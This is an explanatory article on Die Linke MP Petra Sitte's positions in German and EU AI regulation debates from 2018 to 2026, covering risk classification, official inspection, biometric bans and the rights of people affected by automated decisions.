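# Petra Sitte and Die Linke on regulating AI: oversight, transparency and liability

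## The Bundestag's AI commission and the dispute over binding rules, 2018 to 2021

Petra Sitte sat in the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, for the left-wing party Die Linke (The Left) from 2005 to 2025. She was deputy chair of the party's parliamentary group and served on the committees for research and for digital policy. From 2018 to 2020 she was also a full member of the Bundestag's commission of inquiry on artificial intelligence (AI).

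In those years German politicians were deciding whether to create legal duties specific to AI, which systems those duties should cover, and who would enforce them. General law already applied to AI. A company that used software to sort job applications had to obey the ban on discrimination, and anyone who fed personal data into a system had to follow data protection law.

The Bundestag's AI commission was one of three bodies that worked on AI rules at almost the same time. The Data Ethics Commission, an expert panel appointed by the federal government, reported in October 2019. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published a consultation document known as the White Paper in February 2020 and a draft of the AI Act, the EU regulation on artificial intelligence, in April 2021. Die Linke was in opposition in the Bundestag throughout.

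### How the AI commission worked

In a commission of inquiry (Enquete-Kommission), members of parliament and outside experts study a subject together and advise the legislature, but they cannot pass laws. The AI commission had 19 members of parliament and 19 experts, who met a total of 94 times in full session or in smaller project groups, according to Schröder and Röspel (2020), two of its members, who compiled extracts from the final report for trade unionists. The six project groups covered business; the state; health; work, education and research; mobility; and the media. A general part of the report covered questions that cut across these areas, such as risk, discrimination, law and ethics.

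Each of the six parliamentary groups in the Bundestag chaired one of the commission's project groups. Anke Domscheit-Berg chaired the one on the state for Die Linke and also sat in the one on mobility. The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), which gives the membership as of June 2020, lists Sitte in the project groups on health and on the media, and Jessica Tatti in those on business and on work. It also lists two experts under Die Linke, the sociologist Florian Butollo and the computer scientist Katharina Zweig, and two more members of parliament, Achim Kessler and Andreas Wagner, as deputies.

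The commission delivered its report on 28 October 2020. The report ran to about 800 pages and contained 71 dissenting opinions (Sondervoten), in which members record their disagreement with part of the report, and six replies to them. Röspel (2020) said on behalf of the Social Democrats (SPD), in *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung*, that the members had debated, analysed "and sometimes also argued".

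### Cooperation instead of a race

Die Linke had set out its general position two years earlier. The government, a coalition of the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and the SPD, published a national AI strategy in November 2018, and on 12 December the research committee debated three opposition motions on the subject. Sitte was rapporteur for Die Linke's parliamentary group, but the minutes in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2019) attribute the following to the group rather than to her by name.

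The group argued that every country with an AI strategy aimed to lead the field, but that cooperation made more sense because the problems AI might help solve were mostly global. It wanted AI policy to serve sustainability and the common good, which it did not expect businesses to pursue on their own. It wanted the AI commission to meet in public as a rule. It rejected any strategy built on surveillance, citing China's social scoring, and held that the state would have to regulate in this area on constitutional and ethical grounds. It also asked for an international ban on autonomous weapons.

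This suggests that if companies will not aim at the common good voluntarily, binding law has to make them. In the same session, the CDU/CSU warned that regulating too much too early would restrict the freedom of research.

In the research committee, Die Linke voted for the motion by the Greens, who wanted AI systems free of discrimination and a suitable "ethical and legal framework". It voted against the same motion in the home affairs committee and abstained in the defence committee.

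### The 2019 question on lobbying

If the AI strategy served the wrong ends, outside influence was one possible reason. In 2019 Sitte and colleagues submitted a Kleine Anfrage, a parliamentary question that the federal government must answer in writing, about the influence of outside interests on the strategy. They limited it to the research ministry, one of three ministries in charge. The government had already admitted that the consulting firm Roland Berger took part in developing the strategy, and the group wanted to know who was now helping to carry it out.

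In its preamble, the group called such contacts important, provided that different interests got an equal hearing. But it expected disclosure, without having to ask, of which measures came from which outsider's submission and where officials had changed planned wording after receiving one. A member of parliament could then trace a sentence in the strategy back to the association that proposed it.

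In its reply of 9 October 2019, *Einflussnahme von Interessenvertreterinnen und Interessenvertretern auf die Umsetzung der KI-Strategie* (2019), the Bundesregierung said that no complete record of the ministry's contacts existed. The law did not require one, the government wrote, and an efficient administration could not keep one. It had not kept a full list of the position papers it received either. It declined to name staff below the leadership who had attended meetings, citing their right to control their personal data.

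It did supply two lists, but warned that both might be incomplete. The first shows eight contacts between the ministry's leadership and outsiders from January to July 2019, including the engineering company Bosch, the metalworkers' union IG Metall and the digital industry association Bitkom. The second shows 16 events, including an industry federation's panel and the opening of Bitkom's "AI Summit", where the minister gave the keynote. Neither list names a consumer or digital-rights organisation. One such organisation, AlgorithmWatch, had taken part in the expert forums while the ministries were drafting the strategy, and the government had published the responses to an online consultation from that period.

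The government maintained that its leadership had never discussed specific measures with outsiders and that officials had worked out the details alone. It also said it had awarded no outside contracts for carrying out the strategy. These claims may well be true, but nobody could check the one about meetings because there were no records to confirm or refute it. The exchange therefore offers little evidence of how much influence industry had, though it strongly suggests that parliament had no way to find out.

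### Five levels of risk

Two weeks later the Data Ethics Commission (Datenethikkommission) presented its opinion. The government had appointed it in July 2018 and given it a year to propose ethical standards and concrete rules. A Bundestag printed paper from before October 2019 shows that the government had also promised to wait for the opinion before it finished examining what measures were necessary. The commission's advice covered all "algorithmic systems", which included AI but also fairly simple software that scores or ranks people.

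The Data Ethics Commission's central idea was to sort applications by "criticality", or how much harm they could do. The Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2019), a collection of researchers' first reactions, describes five levels with measures for each, and duties that increase with the potential for harm. At level 5, for applications with an unacceptable potential for harm, the commission recommended a complete or partial ban. It also wanted an EU regulation on algorithmic systems, which would apply directly in every member state, and a national centre of expertise to support the work.

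Two examples from that week's debate show how much the consequences of an algorithm's errors can vary. A wrong weather forecast, which is also an algorithm's output, may leave someone caught in the rain. Other software decides by itself, based on a person's origin and social contacts, whether that person goes to prison or is released on bail. A professor of media law in Stuttgart raised the bail case with the Science Media Center and argued that the technology should not be used in that field if the data are biased and nobody can trace how the system reaches its result. The professor added that legislators might have to exclude such uses outright.

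The researchers mostly liked the graduated approach but doubted that it would be easy to apply. One in Paderborn was unsure whether five simple levels could capture the data, the context, the user and the people affected at once. One in Münster asked who would set the levels, whether that process would be democratic, and whether an inspector should examine the algorithm or the data it had learned from. One in Hamburg praised the scheme but feared that a single regulation for all sectors would stay very abstract, and also thought that the 75 recommendations might come to nothing if politicians did not pursue them consistently.

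### Binding law or voluntary ethics

Many companies and governments were writing ethics guidelines for AI at the time. No authority checks whether such guidelines are followed, and a breach leads to nothing worse than embarrassment. A company that follows them also bears expenses that a less scrupulous competitor avoids. A statute names an authority to check compliance and sets a penalty for breaches.

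The Data Ethics Commission favoured legal regulation, writing that ethical principles cannot make it unnecessary, especially where fundamental rights are at stake and an elected legislature has to take the decision. The legislature's role is a matter of legitimacy, because even a company with an excellent code of conduct has no mandate to decide how much privacy or equal treatment other people are owed.

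The Stuttgart professor gave the Science Media Center a small example of a penalty changing companies' behavior. People in Germany with a complaint against Facebook used to have no one in the country to send it to. A German law then required the large networks to appoint an agent to accept legal documents or face a heavy fine, and they complied.

The Data Ethics Commission found that existing data protection and consumer law already offered many tools against harmful uses of data, but that the authorities used them too little, especially against companies with market power. It called this a deficit of enforcement and asked for far better staff and equipment for the supervisory authorities. It also warned that overly rigid laws could slow innovation in Germany, and it wanted technical standards and forms of self-regulation alongside the law.

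Bitkom (2019) responded on the day of publication that the proposals on algorithms went too far and placed nearly all algorithms under general suspicion, when the task was to identify a narrow class of dangerous ones. Its president, Achim Berg, pointed to satnav routes, weather forecasts and song recommendations, and said that very few algorithms carry a risk of discrimination or a danger to life and limb. Bitkom considered a risk assessment for every algorithm unnecessary and, given their number, impossible. It argued that existing law on contracts, consumers, discrimination, liability and data protection should be enough in most cases. "We need more understanding of algorithms, not more bans," Berg said, and Bitkom published a guide to methods for explaining their results.

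The complaint about general suspicion exaggerates the burden of regulation, because a graduated scale imposes few duties on a weather forecast. The complaint is stronger when applied to classification, since someone has to examine an application before assigning it to level 1. The researcher in Münster, who was not defending an industry, had raised much the same question.

Bitkom and the Data Ethics Commission were closer on existing law than the tone suggests, since both thought that it covered a great deal. Bitkom concluded that new rules were mostly superfluous. The commission had looked at how rarely the authorities applied the existing rules, and concluded that the rules needed sharpening and the authorities needed to be better equipped to enforce them. The disagreement therefore depends on a factual question, whether people harmed by an algorithm could in practice get redress under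 the law of 2019, and Bitkom's press release contains no evidence on that.

Bitkom did not argue for replacing law with voluntary ethics, but the internet industry association eco (2019) went further in that direction. It warned that "regulatory fantasies" would slow digitalisation, and favoured an open discussion of digital ethics and companies that take responsibility. On the other side, the federation of consumer organisations (vzbv) listed tasks for the government at national and European level in *Handlungsempfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* (2020). By April 2020 the tone had softened somewhat, and Bitkom's *Stellungnahme zum Abschlussbericht der DEK* (2020) opens by calling the Data Ethics Commission's opinion an important contribution.

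### From five levels to two

The European Commission chose a simpler scheme. Its White Paper of 19 February 2020 divided AI into high-risk and other uses. High-risk applications would have to meet mandatory requirements and could be checked for compliance before they reached the market. The White Paper suggested a voluntary label for the rest.

With two classes, an application just above the dividing line faces all of the new duties, while one just below it faces none. Five levels make that jump smaller but create more boundaries for companies and authorities to dispute.

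The governing parties had doubts about the two classes themselves. In a September 2020 Bundestag motion, *Zukunftstechnologie Künstliche Intelligenz als Erfolgsfaktor für ein starkes und innovatives Europa* (2020), the CDU/CSU and SPD asked for an examination of whether a "dual" system was sufficient, taking into account the advice of the Data Ethics Commission and the AI commission. They argued that an assessment must reflect both the likelihood and the severity of harm, and that the same application can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. In other respects they leaned towards industry. They wanted a more positive view of AI centred on its benefits, were sceptical of a central European supervisory body, and considered self-regulation within a legal framework a good option for low-risk uses.

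### The majority's advice and Die Linke's abstention

When the AI commission reported seven weeks later, its majority took a similar position. Schröder and Röspel reproduce its recommendations on risk. The majority wanted Germany to press for a uniform EU strategy that builds on the White Paper, with suitable certification and approval procedures and voluntary commitments. It wanted companies and authorities to develop practical methods of risk management. It said legislators should avoid a "blanket suspicion" of AI systems and keep requirements proportionate by limiting them to high-risk applications. It also recommended that the transparency required of a system depend on how critical the system is in the particular use.

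The word "criticality" recalls the Data Ethics Commission, and the warning against blanket suspicion closely resembles what Bitkom had said a year earlier. In substance, the majority wanted binding rules for a limited class of systems. It listed both voluntary commitments and official approval but did not say which should apply where. Bitkom (2020) welcomed the report and called it a reference work of lasting value.

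The report also met many union demands. Schröder, who had sat on the national board of the service union ver.di, compared it with 21 of them and marked each one red, yellow or green. He marked 15 green, including a ban on autonomous weapons and a binding check for dangers before anyone uses an AI system. Only two, state-supported part-time work for further training and protection for whistleblowers, were red. The commission also found that existing law barred public authorities from some uses of AI. Courts must be able to review how an official uses discretion, so an authority may not leave a discretionary decision to a system whose reasoning nobody can inspect.

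*Nicht besonders clever* (Hoffmann, 2020), an article in the left-wing weekly Jungle World, reported that all the groups in the Bundestag supported the report except Die Linke, which abstained. Sitte gave the reason in a press release. She wrote that the report lacked proposals for building AI on a different European idea of social and democratic values. It defined Europe's own development merely in competition with the USA and China, and "we consider the focus on pure location logic wrong". By location logic (Standortlogik) she meant treating a country chiefly as a place of business that has to outdo its rivals.

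This repeats the objection of December 2018, but directs it at the commission instead of the government. The governing parties did think in these terms. In their September motion, they wanted Germany and Europe to remain world leaders in AI and warned of a contest between liberal democracies and "digital authoritarianism". But Sitte's "merely" is too strong for the report as a whole. The summary Hoffmann quotes calls for shaping AI democratically, on the basis of an agreement about "a good and just life", and most of what Schröder marked green is unrelated to foreign rivals.

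Members could reject a chapter in a dissenting opinion and still vote for the report, so abstaining on the whole report expressed disagreement with its direction, though more mildly than a vote against. Sitte's stated reason did not concern the rule that only high-risk systems should face requirements, and her abstention does not show that she thought this rule too weak. Hoffmann made the more practical criticism that the project groups had produced no concrete measures and that the members could not agree on an inspectorate for algorithms that the SPD had proposed.

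### Rejected advice or neglected advice

On 5 May 2021, two weeks after the European Commission presented its draft AI Act, the government told the research committee that it had already taken the AI commission's recommendations into account when it updated its strategy in December 2020. It wanted European rules that did not hinder innovation. Sitte was again her group's rapporteur. The minutes, in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2021), show that Die Linke returned to the point she had made about the report and wanted the government to explain what it meant in practice by AI that accorded with European values. The group also asked about AI professorships, the share of women among them and delays in a European cloud project. It did not comment on the draft law or on the White Paper's two classes.

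Its complaint about the Data Ethics Commission came later, in the 2023 Bundestag motion on the AI Act, which lists Sitte first. The complaint concerns the government's own use of AI, rather than a general charge that it had shelved the 75 recommendations. The group had asked about this use in two successive years, and the answers showed that federal authorities were already using AI extensively. According to the motion, they did so without regulation and without applying the public-sector recommendations of the Data Ethics Commission, the AI commission and the expert platform Lernende Systeme.

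Die Linke's complaint was that the government had neglected the advice. The group judged the government's conduct against that advice, which would make little sense if it had thought the advice bad. The advice included the AI commission's report, on which Die Linke had abstained, so the party objected to the report's direction but not to everything in it. Yet the passage covers only what public authorities should do. It is not an endorsement of the five levels of risk, and it does not show whether Die Linke preferred them to the White Paper's two classes.

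## Official inspection before market entry, and outright bans

In June 2023 Die Linke set out its demands for the AI Act in *Künstliche Intelligenz nachhaltig und sozial gerecht regulieren* (Sitte, Domscheit-Berg and colleagues, 2023), which asked the Bundestag to adopt a formal opinion on the draft. Article 23 of the German constitution requires the government to take such an opinion into account when it negotiates in Brussels, although the government may depart from the opinion for important reasons of foreign or European policy. The Council, in which the member states' governments sit, had settled its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament followed on 14 June 2023. Both then had to negotiate the final text with the European Commission in the trilogue. Die Linke wanted to commit the German government to its demands before those talks ended.

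The motion did not succeed. The Bundestag debated it on 6 July 2023 and sent it to the committees on digital policy and legal affairs. On 8 November both recommended rejecting it. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023), only Die Linke voted for the motion, while the three governing groups (the SPD, the Greens and the liberal FDP), the CDU/CSU and the far-right AfD voted against it. A month later the negotiators in Brussels agreed on the AI Act.

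### Who checks a program that ranks job applicants

Die Linke's central demand was that a public authority should check every high-risk system against the AI Act before it goes on the market. Everyone agreed that there should be a check, which lawyers call a conformity assessment, but they disagreed about who should carry it out.

Suppose a software company builds a program that reads job applications and ranks the applicants, and a supermarket chain buys it to pick 20 people out of 400 for interview. The AI Act classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The company must therefore identify and reduce risks to applicants, examine its training data for bias, test the program's accuracy, write technical documentation and make sure that a person can oversee the program. It then checks its own documents and quality controls against the Act's requirements.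 If it is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark, enters the program in an EU database and starts selling it, without any authority having inspected it. Officials can later ask for the documentation, order the company to correct or withdraw the program, and impose a fine.

Under the motion, the company would do the same work but then submit the program to an authority and wait for the result. The training data might come from years when the chain promoted mostly men, and the program might have learned to mark down people with career gaps. A provider checking its own product may overlook this or explain it away, since every week of delay costs it sales. An inspector has no such interest and could find the fault before any applicant is denied an interview. If officials act only after the sale, somebody has to notice the problem first, and rejected applicants seldom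 know how a program scored them.

The Act requires outside checks in some cases. The provider of a biometric system must have it assessed by an independent testing organisation, known as a notified body, unless the provider follows recognised standards. AI inside a product such as a medical device goes through that product's existing checks. But notified bodies are mostly private companies, and for hiring, credit scoring, education and most other listed uses, providers assess their own systems. The EU therefore did not adopt the general demand for official inspection before market entry.

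### Sitte's comparison with medicines

Sitte opened the plenary debate by asking her colleagues whether they could imagine taking a medicine that nobody had tested for effectiveness or even approved. According to the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2023), she argued that the "risks and side effects" of AI would go unchecked across wide areas of use. She said a few large companies were working behind closed doors on a technology that mattered to everyone, and she wanted an authority to inspect it before use.

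The comparison with medicines works in that neither a patient nor a job applicant can judge the product themselves. It describes the AI Act less accurately, because the Act requires the provider to test a high-risk system even where no official does. Medicines also stay the same after approval, while a company may retrain its ranking program several times a year. The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial change. Under the motion, the company would have to wait for the authority again after each such change, and Die Linke proposed neither a deadline for the decision nor a rule for what happens if the authority misses one.

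The AfD was mainly concerned about cost. Its member Barbara Benkstein told the digital committee that risk classification must not create administrative and financial hurdles that keep small companies and start-ups out of the market. This is a fair objection to any inspection with a fixed price, because the same fee is a much heavier burden for a company with ten employees than for a large corporation.

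Die Linke had anticipated the staffing problem. It wanted the government to name at least one national authority and fund it well enough to carry out the inspections at all times. That answers the objection in principle, but the motion does not estimate how many systems the authority would have to inspect or how many people it would need. The SPD considered the demand premature because nobody could design an authority before knowing what the final Act would require of it. Anna Christmann of the economics ministry, speaking for the government, preferred to leave supervision to the authorities already responsible for each sector. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023), she also wanted to keep supervision separate from accrediting testing bodies, to avoid bottlenecks.

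Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU/CSU preferred separate rules for fields such as transport and law, and did not want Germany to become "world champion" in regulation. But he also wanted authorities to enforce the AI Act to the same standard across Europe. He pointed to data protection, where Ireland apparently allows things that Germany forbids, and Bavaria allows things that Lower Saxony forbids. Die Linke did not address how such differences could affect official inspection. If each country's authority can approve a system for the whole EU market, a provider has reason to apply to the most lenient one.

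### General-purpose models

Die Linke also wanted to treat all general-purpose AI systems as high-risk, including foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. This proposal met more opposition than any other in the motion. Armand Zorn of the SPD said that the law should regulate uses of the technology rather than the technology itself. He preferred regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test a system with the authorities before selling it. Ronja Kemmer of the CDU/CSU argued for assessing the concrete applications built on a model, and the Greens wanted a more balanced and flexible solution. Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP called the motion the epitome of hostility to technology and predicted that development would move to China and the USA.

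The structure of the Act supported Zorn and Kemmer's position. The Act defines high risk largely by field of use, but a model that can write both a birthday poem and a job reference belongs to no single field, so an inspector would struggle to say which of its errors matter.

Sitte and her Die Linke colleagues said Bundestag hearings on generative AI had shown that the providers of these systems are technically best able to comply with regulation. If the maker of the applicant-ranking program builds it on another company's language model, for example, it cannot examine that model's training data for bias. A law that covers only the finished program therefore puts the duty on the company less able to fulfil it.

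The Act applies to anyone who sells in the EU, so a company would not escape inspection by moving its laboratory to California, which weakens Funke-Kaiser's prediction. The company might, however, decide not to offer its model in Europe. The motion fits poorly with Sitte's call in the same debate for stronger European support for open-source software, whose code anyone can use. It contains no exception for open-source models, and a university that gives a model away earns nothing from it to pay for an inspection. Barbara Lenk of the AfD raised a similar worry about German developers and named the open-source image generator Stable Diffusion as an example.

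The EU chose separate rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, providers have had to document these models, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. No authority has to approve a model before release, so the EU met the demand only in part. But the duties apply to a model regardless of how it is used, which is closer to Die Linke's approach than to Zorn's.

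The SPD and the Greens agreed with other parts of the motion, including labels for AI-generated content and more training in the use of AI. The SPD also supported understandable explanations of AI decisions, and the Greens supported a register of AI in public administration. But both voted against the motion, the Greens citing the classification of foundation models and the SPD finding the text as a whole not fully thought through.

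### Equal treatment, time limits and research

Die Linke made three further demands about possible gaps in the rules. One was that risk assessment should not differ between applications within the high-risk category. The wording covers only systems that already count as high-risk, so it does not go as far as Kemmer's reading, which was that an application would always fall into the same category whatever the context. In practice, the demand would have meant assessing the ranking program and a face recognition system in the same way.

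The EU rejected this. The Act sets different routes for conformity assessment, and it also lets a provider exempt a system in a listed field if the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting incoming documents, and poses no significant risk. The ranking program could not qualify for this exemption because it profiles individual people.

Die Linke largely got what it wanted on real-world tests. It had asked for time limits, without exception, on sandboxes and tests under real conditions. The Act limits tests outside a sandbox to six months, with one extension of up to six more. Participation in a sandbox is also temporary, though authorities can extend it. It is unclear how much of a problem open-ended tests were in Germany. When Benkstein asked in committee how many AI sandboxes the government was funding and whether any were permanent, Christmann could not say from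 memory.

The Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Die Linke wanted this exemption to end once a system became available to the general public or outside the research institutions involved. A university could then have tested a chatbot among its own researchers, but would have had to comply with the Act before putting it on a public website.

Funke-Kaiser objected that this would restrict research institutions. The clause would mainly have restricted the release of working systems, though that also matters to scientists, who check each other's results partly by trying out the systems. The final Act does not contain Die Linke's clause, but it covers part of what the group wanted, because a chatbot open to everyone for everyday use would hardly count as "solely" for research. A system that one institute passes to another for research remains exempt.

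### The bans

Die Linke considered inspection insufficient for some uses of AI and asked for a ban on them. The AI Act's list of prohibited practices, which has applied since February 2025, only partly overlaps with Die Linke's list.

| Use that Die Linke wanted to ban | AI Act as adopted in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Live biometric identification in public space, for example by face | Bans it for law enforcement, except to find victims and missing persons, avert grave threats such as a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes | Partly met |
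| Biometric identification afterwards, from recordings | Allows it as high-risk; police generally need authorisation to search for a suspect and may not search indiscriminately | Refused |
| Sorting people in public space by biometric features | Bans inferring such things as race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation | Partly met |
| Emotion recognition | Bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Partly met |
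| Predictive policing | Bans predicting a person's crimes solely from a profile or personality traits; does not ban predictions about places | Partly met |
| Covert influence on voters, for example by showing political advertising only to certain groups | Treats systems meant to influence voting as high-risk; bans manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm | Refused |
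| Assessing the behaviour and performance of schoolchildren | Treats the evaluation of learning and the monitoring of exams as high-risk | Refused, except for emotion recognition |

Most of the debate was about biometric identification. Sitte reminded the governing groups that their coalition agreement had ruled it out in public spaces, both live and retrospectively. Tobias Bacherle of the Greens replied that his group still wanted a complete ban, but that this was no longer an option in the trilogue. The European Parliament's position, which he called the last barrier, ruled out live identification entirely and required a judge's approval for later searches. Jarzombek opposed most of the motion but welcomed the European Parliament's limits.

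In November Sitte asked the government whether it would accept identification from recordings, which she said would make blanket surveillance possible. She cited criticism from almost 30 civil society organisations. Her group also submitted a parliamentary question about the trilogue, *Die Positionen der Bundesregierung in der weiteren Verhandlung zur KI-Verordnung* (Sitte, Gohlke and colleagues). Christmann answered in committee that the government still wanted to exclude live identification. On recordings it took a "more differentiated" view and had not finished coordinating its position, because it saw a need to analyse evidence. The final Act also fell short of Bacherle's last barrier, since it permits live identification in the cases listed above.

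The objection to a ban without exceptions was stronger for emotion recognition. Kemmer described a health project in southern Germany that used the technology with autistic children. Die Linke's wording would have stopped the project. The Act bans the technology where an employer or school has power over the person observed, but leaves room for medical uses.

Lenk opposed the motion, arguing that AI is a neutral tool whose effects depend on the user's intentions. She said a drone camera can film climbers on a rock face, or follow citizens through a city and brand their behaviour as socially undesirable. But a ban on particular uses is compatible with this view. Die Linke did not ask for a ban on cameras, and her second example resembles the surveillance the party wanted to prevent.

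The two main demands, official inspection and bans, are connected because where the EU rejected a ban, it often classified the use as high-risk instead, and in most of these fields the provider checks its own product. A company that sells software for grading schoolchildren's essays assesses the software itself, as does the maker of the ranking program.

### The German authority and the postponed duties

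Each member state had to name authorities to supervise the Act. Germany did so in a law the Bundestag adopted on 11 June 2026 (Bundestag, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026). Sitte had left parliament by then, and Sonja Lemke was Die Linke's rapporteur.

The law makes the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which also regulates telecommunications and energy, the central supervisor wherever no specialised authority is responsible. The agency will also take complaints from citizens, advise companies and run at least one sandbox, according to heise online's *Bundestag passes AI law*. Bitkom welcomed the choice of agency in *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026). Bitkom also warned, heise online reported, that Germany's 16 federal states might assess identical systems differently. The Bundesrat, which represents those states, decided not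 to call the mediation committee, according to Land Berlin's *Ergebnisliste mit Abstimmungsverhalten des Landes Berlin*.

Die Linke had wanted a national authority since 2023 and called the new structures overdue in the digital committee, but it abstained there on 10 June 2026. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), it objected because the same people would run the Federal Network Agency and a new, supposedly independent chamber for market surveillance. Die Linke doubted that this met the Act's standard of independence. A day later, the group voted against the law in the plenary, together with the Greens and the AfD, as heise online reported.

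The group did support the coalition's amendments to the bill, which require the government to evaluate the new structure after 18 months and again within three years. It also voted for an unsuccessful resolution by the Greens that would have ruled out biometric identification in public space, both live and from recordings. In 2023 the Greens, then in government, had voted against a motion with the same demand.

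The new authority does not inspect every high-risk system before it goes on sale. A citizen had petitioned the Bundestag for a permanent body to approve and monitor AI technologies, and the committee replied that the law partly met this request. The part it met was monitoring. The AfD put the cost of this at €49 million a year, with 43 new posts at the Federal Network Agency. heise online reports the same total, with €15.9 million for the federal government and €33.1 million for the states. Inspecting all high-risk systems in advance would cost more, though nobody in these debates calculated how much.

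In committee, Die Linke also urged the government to oppose any delay or weakening of the EU's AI rules. A few weeks later, the EU postponed the main duties through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The amendment moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

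The duties for hiring software would otherwise have begun in August 2026. As of December 2026, the company with the ranking program can therefore sell it without an official inspection or the Act's own conformity assessment. If the company starts selling the program before the new date, the high-risk duties will generally apply to it only if the company later changes its design significantly.

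## Transparency, discrimination and the rights of people affected

Official inspection before sale could catch some of a program's faults, but others appear only when it is used to assess a particular person. In the 2023 motion, Sitte and colleagues listed groups they considered especially exposed to discrimination by AI: children, disabled people, the elderly, migrants without permanent residence in Germany and people on benefits. They asked for particularly high standards of transparency and explainability for these groups, and for a right to have mistakes corrected.

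German equal treatment law protects only some of the people affected. The General Equal Treatment Act forbids discrimination based on age, disability or ethnic origin, among other grounds, but its list does not include residence status or living on benefits.

### How a program discriminates without anyone intending it

Die Linke had argued since January 2022 that people wrongly regard technical solutions as neutral and less prone to error than human decisions. The group wrote this in the preamble to its first parliamentary question on the federal government's own AI, and the government answered the question that month.

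Suppose a benefits office trains a program to find fraud using past cases. These show the fraud that officials found, which may differ from the fraud that took place. Suppose also that two districts each have 1,000 claimants, 20 of whom are cheating. If officials checked 500 people in the first district and 100 in the second, they would find about ten cheats in the first and two in the second. The records would show five times as much fraud in the first district. A program trained on them would send officials back there, where they would find still more. If many recent migrants live in that district, the program would disadvantage them although nobody entered anyone's origin. A statistician could correct for this, but only if the office also recorded the checks that found nothing.

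Deleting nationality from the data does not prevent discrimination, because a postcode or the language of an application form can reveal much the same thing. A program can also misjudge people from small groups. If few claimants in the records are disabled, it learns what normal finances look like mostly from everyone else, and may treat irregular payments for care or equipment as suspicious.

Lemke, Bünger and colleagues (2025), in *Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz im Geschäftsbereich der Bundesregierung*, went further and wrote that AI systems systematically disadvantage women, Black people, queer people and disabled people, among others. That is too general, since the effect depends on the data and whether anyone corrects them. Human judgement can be just as skewed. In the example, officials had concentrated on one district before the program existed, but a program spreads their habit to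 every office that uses it.

### Four rights for a claimant under suspicion

In a hypothetical case, a jobcentre uses a program that scores claimants for suspected fraud. A woman on basic income support gets a high score, and a caseworker stops her payments. Die Linke wanted four rights for anyone whom an automated or partly automated decision affects legally or in a similarly serious way.

She could demand that a person review the decision. This matters because when fraud is rare, even a fairly accurate program flags mostly honest people. If 100 out of 10,000 claimants cheat, and the program catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, it flags 585 people. Of these, 495 are honest, so a reviewer who trusts the score will be wrong in about 85% of the flagged cases.

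She could also demand an understandable explanation of the procedure and its parameters. She might learn that her score rose because of three transfers of €200 and a second adult registered at her address. She could then use the right to see the personal data behind the decision and find out that the second adult is a former flatmate who moved out in March.

The fourth right was to be told under what circumstances the decision would have gone in her favour. The jobcentre might tell her that the transfers alone would not have triggered the flag. She would then know to send proof that the flatmate has left, and that she need not spend weeks documenting a loan from her sister.

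The clause also covered people indirectly affected by a decision, presumably including her children. But Die Linke did not set a deadline for the review or ask for payments to continue in the meantime, and these protections could matter more than a good explanation to someone with no savings.

If claimants are told what would have changed the result, people who want to cheat also learn what to hide. This is a reasonable worry in fraud detection, where anyone who knew the exact threshold for suspicious transfers could plan to stay below it. EU data protection law lets member states restrict access to information for such reasons, but the motion contained no exception.

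### What the law already gives her

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions apply to contracts, explicit consent and laws that contain suitable safeguards. The word "solely" is the main obstacle for the claimant, because a caseworker stopped her payments. Die Linke's wording avoided this problem by including partly automated decisions.

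In December 2023, six months after the motion, the EU Court of Justice narrowed this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had contributed to the refusal of a loan. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Otherwise the lender could say a person had decided, the agency could say it had only supplied a number, and the applicant could hold neither to Article 22. A court might apply the same reasoning to a jobcentre that almost always follows its computer program, though the judgment concerned two separate companies.

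In February 2025, the court ruled on explanations in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court said the customer could demand to know which procedure and principles the agency had applied to their data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the agency might meet this duty by explaining how far different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation comes close to Die Linke's fourth right, although the court treated it as one possible form of explanation.

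Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer, in this case the jobcentre. The right applies to decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems, even if a person took the final decision. The jobcentre would have to explain the program's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not give the claimant a right to human review or to be told what would have led to a better result. The AI Act classes systems that authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits as high-risk. But the EU has postponed the high-risk rules for such fields to December 2027, so the claimant probably cannot rely on Article 86 before then.

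The GDPR already entitles her to a copy of her personal data, whether or not software made the decision. German social law also generally gives her written reasons, access to her file and a hearing before the jobcentre cuts or withdraws a benefit. If she objects, the authority has to reconsider, though her payments usually remain stopped in the meantime. The motion would therefore have added less for her than for a rejected job applicant, who has no comparable objection procedure and often receives no reasons.

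### Systems that are hard to explain, and trade secrets

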